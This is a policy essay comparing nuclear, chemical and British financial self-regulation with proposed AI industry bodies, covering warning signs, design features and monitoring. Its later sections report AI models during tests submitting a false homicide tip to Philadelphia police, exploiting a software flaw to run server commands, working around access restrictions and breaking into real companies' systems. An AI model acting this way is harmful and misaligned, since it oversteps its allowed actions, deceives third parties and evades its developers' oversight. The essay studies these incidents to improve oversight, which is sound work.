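The American nuclear power and chemical industries also set up self-regulatory schemes, in both cases to improve safety after serious accidents. The nuclear scheme had inspectors from outside each company and the backing of a federal regulator, and its main historian judged it a success. The chemical scheme had neither, and its members improved no faster than companies that had not joined.

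### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the operators of America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of each other*, found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident, and he gives INPO much of the credit for transforming them. His title refers to the operators' fear that an accident at any one plant would turn the public against all of them.

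INPO sends teams into each plant, including experienced staff from other operators, and rates what they find. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The operators' mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection costs money even though INPO keeps its reports private. INPO can also go to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It had done so twice by the late 1990s, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

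How much of the improvement was due to INPO is hard to tell, because every operator joined and left no plants outside the scheme for comparison. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the accident also brought more public regulation and tougher enforcement. Nuclear operators hardly competed with one another, so one that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less, a protection AI developers don't have.

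The chemical industry's scheme, Responsible Care, dates from October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans thought well of the industry, down from 30 per cent ten years earlier. The industry's trade association made the scheme a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose how much and which kind, and could have met this requirement by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

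In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, using emissions figures the plants had to report to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and type.

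Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than similar companies that did not. In the simpler comparisons, members also reduced their pollution more slowly, but this gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The study shows no sign that the scheme helped, but it does not show that it made its members worse. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 members kept to their old pace of reduction while other companies sped up.

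The study measured emissions, not accidents or injuries to workers, and members may have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported more carefully. But its explanation is plausible: membership gave careless companies the same badge as careful ones, and outsiders could not tell them apart. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified weaknesses of this kind in the scheme and argued for regulating the industry differently.

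Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's later view of what the better schemes have in common: an outside threat that disciplines members, an impartial check on compliance (often by a third party), and a forum for changing the rules. INPO had all three. The Frontier Model Forum offers a place for discussion but no outside check, and SAFA has no reported penalties.

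### Seven warning signs

The British record suggests seven warning signs that an outsider could look for without access to confidential papers. In the table, "present" means that the sign is visible now, not that the body has failed.

| Warning sign | British instance | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as reported by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms stay out or pick their regulator | Prudential refused to join the PIA | Present | Present in the plans |
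| The budget depends on a few members | FIMBRA needed the life insurers to pay for its failed advisers | Present | Unknown, but likely |
| Outsiders find the failures first | Mirror pensioners warned IMRO about Maxwell's investments | Present among its members | Unknown |
| An unwelcome disclosure rule keeps being postponed | Buyers waited more than five years to see advisers' commission | Possibly present | Unknown |
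| Each overseer assumes another is watching | The Bank of England relied on Singapore's regulators over Barings | Unknown | Unknown |
| Remedies take years | The pensions review lasted eight years | Unknown, as it offers no remedies | Unknown |
| The body speaks for the industry and polices it | The British Bankers' Association represented the banks and ran LIBOR | Absent, as it does not police | Unknown |

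Membership is the easiest to check, because bodies publish lists. Several large developers are outside the Forum, Meta is not expected in SAFA's first assessments, and some developers could follow a rival alliance's guidelines instead. But broad membership does not by itself show that a body is effective. The chemical companies in Responsible Care's trade association made most of the industry's output, yet the scheme had no visible effect on their emissions.

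Dependence on a few members for funding is a less informative warning sign for AI than it was for FIMBRA, because any body for the largest developers will have few members. A more useful warning sign is a company's ability to stop paying when it dislikes a decision. The Forum's three-year funding commitment gives it some protection against this.

By May 2026 the Forum had still not brought governments into its main exchange of information, though nobody had set a deadline for doing so. If the Forum or SAFA announces a deadline and then postpones it more than once, that would be a warning sign, because it would closely resemble LAUTRO's handling of commission disclosure.

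Two organisations can each leave a check to the other, as a recent case involving Anthropic shows. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to take place in a closed environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. This failure was between a developer and its contractor, so it is weak evidence about the Forum or SAFA. The same thing could happen on a larger scale if a developer's auditor, SAFA, the government's testing centre and a state regulator shared responsibility for the same model. An outsider could ask each of them which tests it ran itself and which results it took from others.

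Combining lobbying with policing matters because trade associations exist partly to manage their industry's reputation. Nash, who studied environmental codes in several American industries, found that associations impose them where the public thinks an industry is inherently unsafe or untrustworthy. King and Lenox add that an association can deal with a bad reputation by changing what people think, without fixing the problem that caused it. For SAFA, the warning sign would be a chief executive who judges the companies' models and also argues their case against new laws.

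None of these signs is proof that a body will fail. Practitioners ran the Takeover Panel, and it depended on a small group of banks, yet it worked well for decades. The signs are most worrying when several appear together and the people whom a failure would hurt cannot see what is going on.

### The false police tip

Detection matters because the other protections depend on somebody noticing a problem. The best-documented recent case involves a minor incident that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026.

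That July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Anthropic told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account.

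One of the pages was about an unsolved murder, on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July the model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asking the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The page did not describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

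The tip did no known damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic and then found it in the site's records.

Anthropic did not discover what had happened until 28 September. It told the police on 7 October, according to the police and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or on 8 October, according to Anthropic's own report. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

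By the police's dates, 81 days passed between the tip and the warning. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the problem and another nine to report it. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents would have shortened the delay by only six days, even if it had applied and the clock had started when Anthropic discovered the tip. It might not have applied, since a tip that no detective read hardly counts as a critical incident.

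Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases from the same investigation, in which Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had told the White House and every agency involved. It has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

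In this case the company found its own failure, which counts in its favour. Other recent failures came to light because of outsiders:

- The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic checked its old test records for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. It found three, and neither Anthropic nor the companies affected had noticed them before.
- The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how an outside tip in April 2026 alerted Anthropic that contractors were using models they had no permission to use. The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.
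- Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of press reports, Google did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal approached it.

There is no public sign that the Forum found any of these. Its private exchange may have helped members respond, but outsiders cannot tell. The 90-minute response suggests these companies can act quickly once they know about a problem, so the larger weakness is in noticing it.

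### What the SROs had on paper

Nine design features could make an AI body less likely to repeat the British failures. The SROs already had several of them in some form.

| Design feature | Did the British system have it on paper? | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| A public supervisor able to overrule and replace the body | Mostly. SIB could withdraw recognition, and until 1989 it could rewrite an SRO's rules | SIB relied on the SROs' assessments of themselves, and withdrawal was usually too drastic |
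| Compulsory membership | Partly. Firms needed authorisation but could choose a regulator | Large firms used the choice to bargain |
| An independent board majority | No. The Act required some independent people but set no number | Practitioners dominated; the PIA later gave equal seats to each side |
| Levies no member can withhold | Partly. The SROs could levy their members for compensation | Sun Life went to court, and other insurers seemed ready to hold back payment |
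| Inspection that does not rely on firms' own accounts | Partly. SROs had to monitor their members adequately | IMRO trusted returns and assurances |
| Incident reports to government | Partly. SROs had to share information with other regulators | They could share only what they had noticed |
| Protected whistleblowing | No | Parliament did not pass a general law protecting whistleblowers until 1998 |
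| Published findings | Partly. SIB published some studies | It withheld the full review of IMRO |
| A dated outside review | No | Reviews followed scandals, and SIB's own chairman wrote the main one |

The SROs' formal powers did not save them, mainly because a regulator has to know about misconduct before it can punish it. IMRO could have expelled Maxwell's firms at any time, but its inspectors thought everything was in order. SIB could have acted against IMRO, but it judged IMRO largely by IMRO's own reports. Design features that brought in outside information would therefore probably have helped more than another sanction.

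### Authority over the industry

The comparison between INPO and Responsible Care is the best evidence for **a public supervisor**. INPO could report a stubborn operator to a regulator with the power to close its plant, whereas a chemical company that ignored its trade association faced little more than embarrassment. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the two industries differed in other ways and the Takeover Panel managed for decades without a statutory supervisor.

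A supervisor can also neglect its job. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the American watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 nuclear plants had not carried out. The NRC had declared some of these issues "resolved" as early as 1978. POGO was campaigning for tougher regulation, but its complaint closely resembles the one against SIB, which also trusted reports of improvement without checking them.

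The main drawback is that the supervisor needs its own experts. Thomas thinks the SEC has unmatched experience of overseeing industry bodies but lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor from CAISI, which has more of the expertise. A supervisor good enough to overrule the industry could instead regulate it directly, which might be simpler, but checking the industry body's work takes fewer people. Repeating one in ten of its assessments, for example, would take far fewer testers than carrying out all of them.

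**Compulsory membership** also has good evidence behind it. Responsible Care attracted the dirtier companies, so customers could not use membership to judge a company's safety. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the related problem of free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Compulsion deals with companies that would otherwise stay outside, but it needs inspections and penalties to deal with those that join and make no effort.

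Google's proposal would phase in mandatory testing of AI models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and then, once the process had been shown to work, as a condition of selling in the United States. This could delay each model by up to a month, which matters because the leading model changes every few weeks.

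A fair objection to compulsory membership is that it gives lasting power to the companies that designed the body. Making membership voluntary at first reduces that danger, because Congress could see how the body behaved before requiring companies to join. But someone has to decide when the process has proved itself, and if the members decide, they may find reasons to wait, as LAUTRO and SIB did over commission.

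### Boards and budgets

An **independent board majority** is a sensible precaution and easy to adopt, but there is little evidence that it works on its own. FINRA has one, and critics still accuse FINRA of conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire interests that pull the board away from the public's priorities. This is a serious risk in AI, where people with the right knowledge move easily between companies, universities and government.

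The best objection to independent members is that they may not understand what they are voting on. Thomas replies that they need judgement and experience of challenging powerful organisations more than scientific distinction, since technical staff would draft the rules. IMRO's record supports him, because its staff knew the fund management business but lacked scepticism. A former fraud prosecutor might have asked better questions about Maxwell than another fund manager.

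A **levy that no member can withhold** would protect the body from threats to cut its funding. The Sun Life dispute is direct evidence of this danger, though it is a single case and was about compensation rather than the regulator's running costs. The Council on Foreign Relations article gives a second example, the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

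Thomas's remedy is for the statute to set upper and lower limits for his levy on computing power, so that nobody could underfund the body or let it grow unchecked. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would let industry pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, but would allow no money from AI companies to influence what counts as "safe". This would make the body more independent of industry, but the money would have to come from government or charities, which can also withdraw it.

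Thomas's levy would still draw much of its money from AI developers, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models and are also among the largest suppliers of computing power. A levy set by law would at least stop them from refusing to pay after an unwelcome decision. The suppliers would also pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI, including small companies with no say in how the body spent the money.

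### Inspections, incident reports and whistleblowers

**Inspection that does not rely on firms' own accounts** has the strongest support in the British record. The PIA's inspection of Royal & SunAlliance may have caught thousands of pension cases that the insurer would have missed, while IMRO's trust in paperwork illustrates the risk of not inspecting this way. The contrast between INPO's visits and Responsible Care's self-grading also supports independent inspection, although that comparison has the weaknesses already mentioned.

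An AI safety body would first need access to companies' models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, outside testers now see models at each company's discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. A company can therefore choose what they see. Thomas would have inspectors examine the whole life of a model, including its training data and its use inside the company. He would also keep the inspectors separate from the staff who design the tests, so that nobody judges whether their own test worked.

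An inspector could check a company's monitoring directly, for example by placing a harmless dummy form among the pages that the company's agents visit during tests and timing how long the company takes to notice that an agent has submitted it. In the Philadelphia case, that time would have been 72 days. This check does not require agreement on whether a model is safe, so it is useful while the science is unsettled.

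Inspections need highly paid engineers and create a security risk that FINRA never faced. A body with early access to every leading model would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and one break-in could expose several companies. This risk is the best objection to a single central inspectorate. Inspectors could reduce it by working inside each company and taking away only their conclusions, though they would then depend on the company for their equipment and records.

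**Incident reports to government** would let officials see patterns that no single company could see. The evidence for their value is moderate. Several companies' models reached real systems during tests in 2026, and Anthropic reviewed its records only because OpenAI had published its own case. An earlier report to a common authority might have prompted companies to check their records sooner. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories told the Senate that AI companies had not been fully transparent about models escaping control before release.

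Officials would also have to sort the reports. If companies had to report every odd action by an agent, officials could miss a few important cases among thousands of trivial ones. Ziosi and her colleagues list this sorting among the questions California still has to settle. They also want the state to make sure that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

A stronger objection is that starting the deadline when a company discovers an incident gives the company a reason not to look hard. A company with poor monitoring would discover and report fewer incidents, and might appear safer than a careful competitor. Regulators could partly correct for this by recording how long each incident went unnoticed and inspecting how well each company monitors its models.

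**Protected whistleblowing** reveals what employees already know. The British evidence consists of individual cases, but similar ones recur. Staff inside the banks knew about the false LIBOR estimates, and at least one director at Morgan Grenfell knew of serious problems there. The letter to the Senate mentions several whistleblower accounts from the AI industry in summer 2026. California's law already protects some employees.

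Legal protection for whistleblowers costs little, but it may do little for someone whose skills only a handful of companies want, because even if her employer may be unable to dismiss her, others can still decline to hire her. Thomas suggests that each developer appoint safety officers, who could hold a licence from the industry body and sit on a committee with direct access to its board. He borrows the idea of the committee from the body that sets reliability standards for the American electricity grid. A licence would give safety staff a professional standing that did not depend on their current employer, though an industry body could also withdraw licences from people it finds troublesome.

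### Publication and outside review

King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because the government required chemical plants to publish their emissions. They note that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible. King says that, according to a federal government report, the study then helped the programme to improve. The case is good evidence that **published findings** let outsiders find out whether a scheme works, but weaker evidence that publication makes an industry safer, partly because the claim of improvement comes from King, who co-wrote the study.

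INPO is the best argument for keeping some findings private. It did not make its inspection reports public, and it may have got franker answers from plant staff as a result. AI testing also produces findings that nobody should publish, such as working jailbreaks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, some test results will themselves be national security secrets.

A body could keep such details private and still publish a good deal:

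- which companies it inspected, and when;
- which tests each model went through before release;
- how many incidents each company reported, and how many days it took to notice them;
- which recommendations a company had not carried out by the agreed date.

The last item would have helped investors in Britain, who had no way of knowing that SIB had worried about IMRO's monitoring since 1988. Publication would also have embarrassed SIB, which is a reason to make it a legal duty.

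An **outside review by a set date** has the least direct evidence. No British SRO had one, so we can't tell from their history whether it would have helped. Responsible Care ran for about a decade before King and Lenox published their results, which gave the industry years to claim that the programme was working.

Congress or the founding companies could name an AI body's reviewer, the review date and what the reviewer would measure when they set the body up. The measures might include how often inspectors found problems that the companies had missed, how long incidents went unnoticed, and whether the body had ever acted against one of its founders. Choosing the measures in advance would make it harder to pick flattering ones later. The review would cost little compared with the inspections.

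The most serious objection is to the review's timing. Two years is short for building an institution, but several generations of models could appear in that time, and members might behave well only until the reviewer had left. Repeat reviews at shorter intervals, such as a year, would help with both problems. The reviewer's findings would also need consequences. If a bad review automatically ended the body's legal privileges, such as an antitrust exemption, its members would have to persuade Congress to restore them. SIB, by contrast, had to decide for itself whether to take the drastic step of withdrawing an SRO's recognition.
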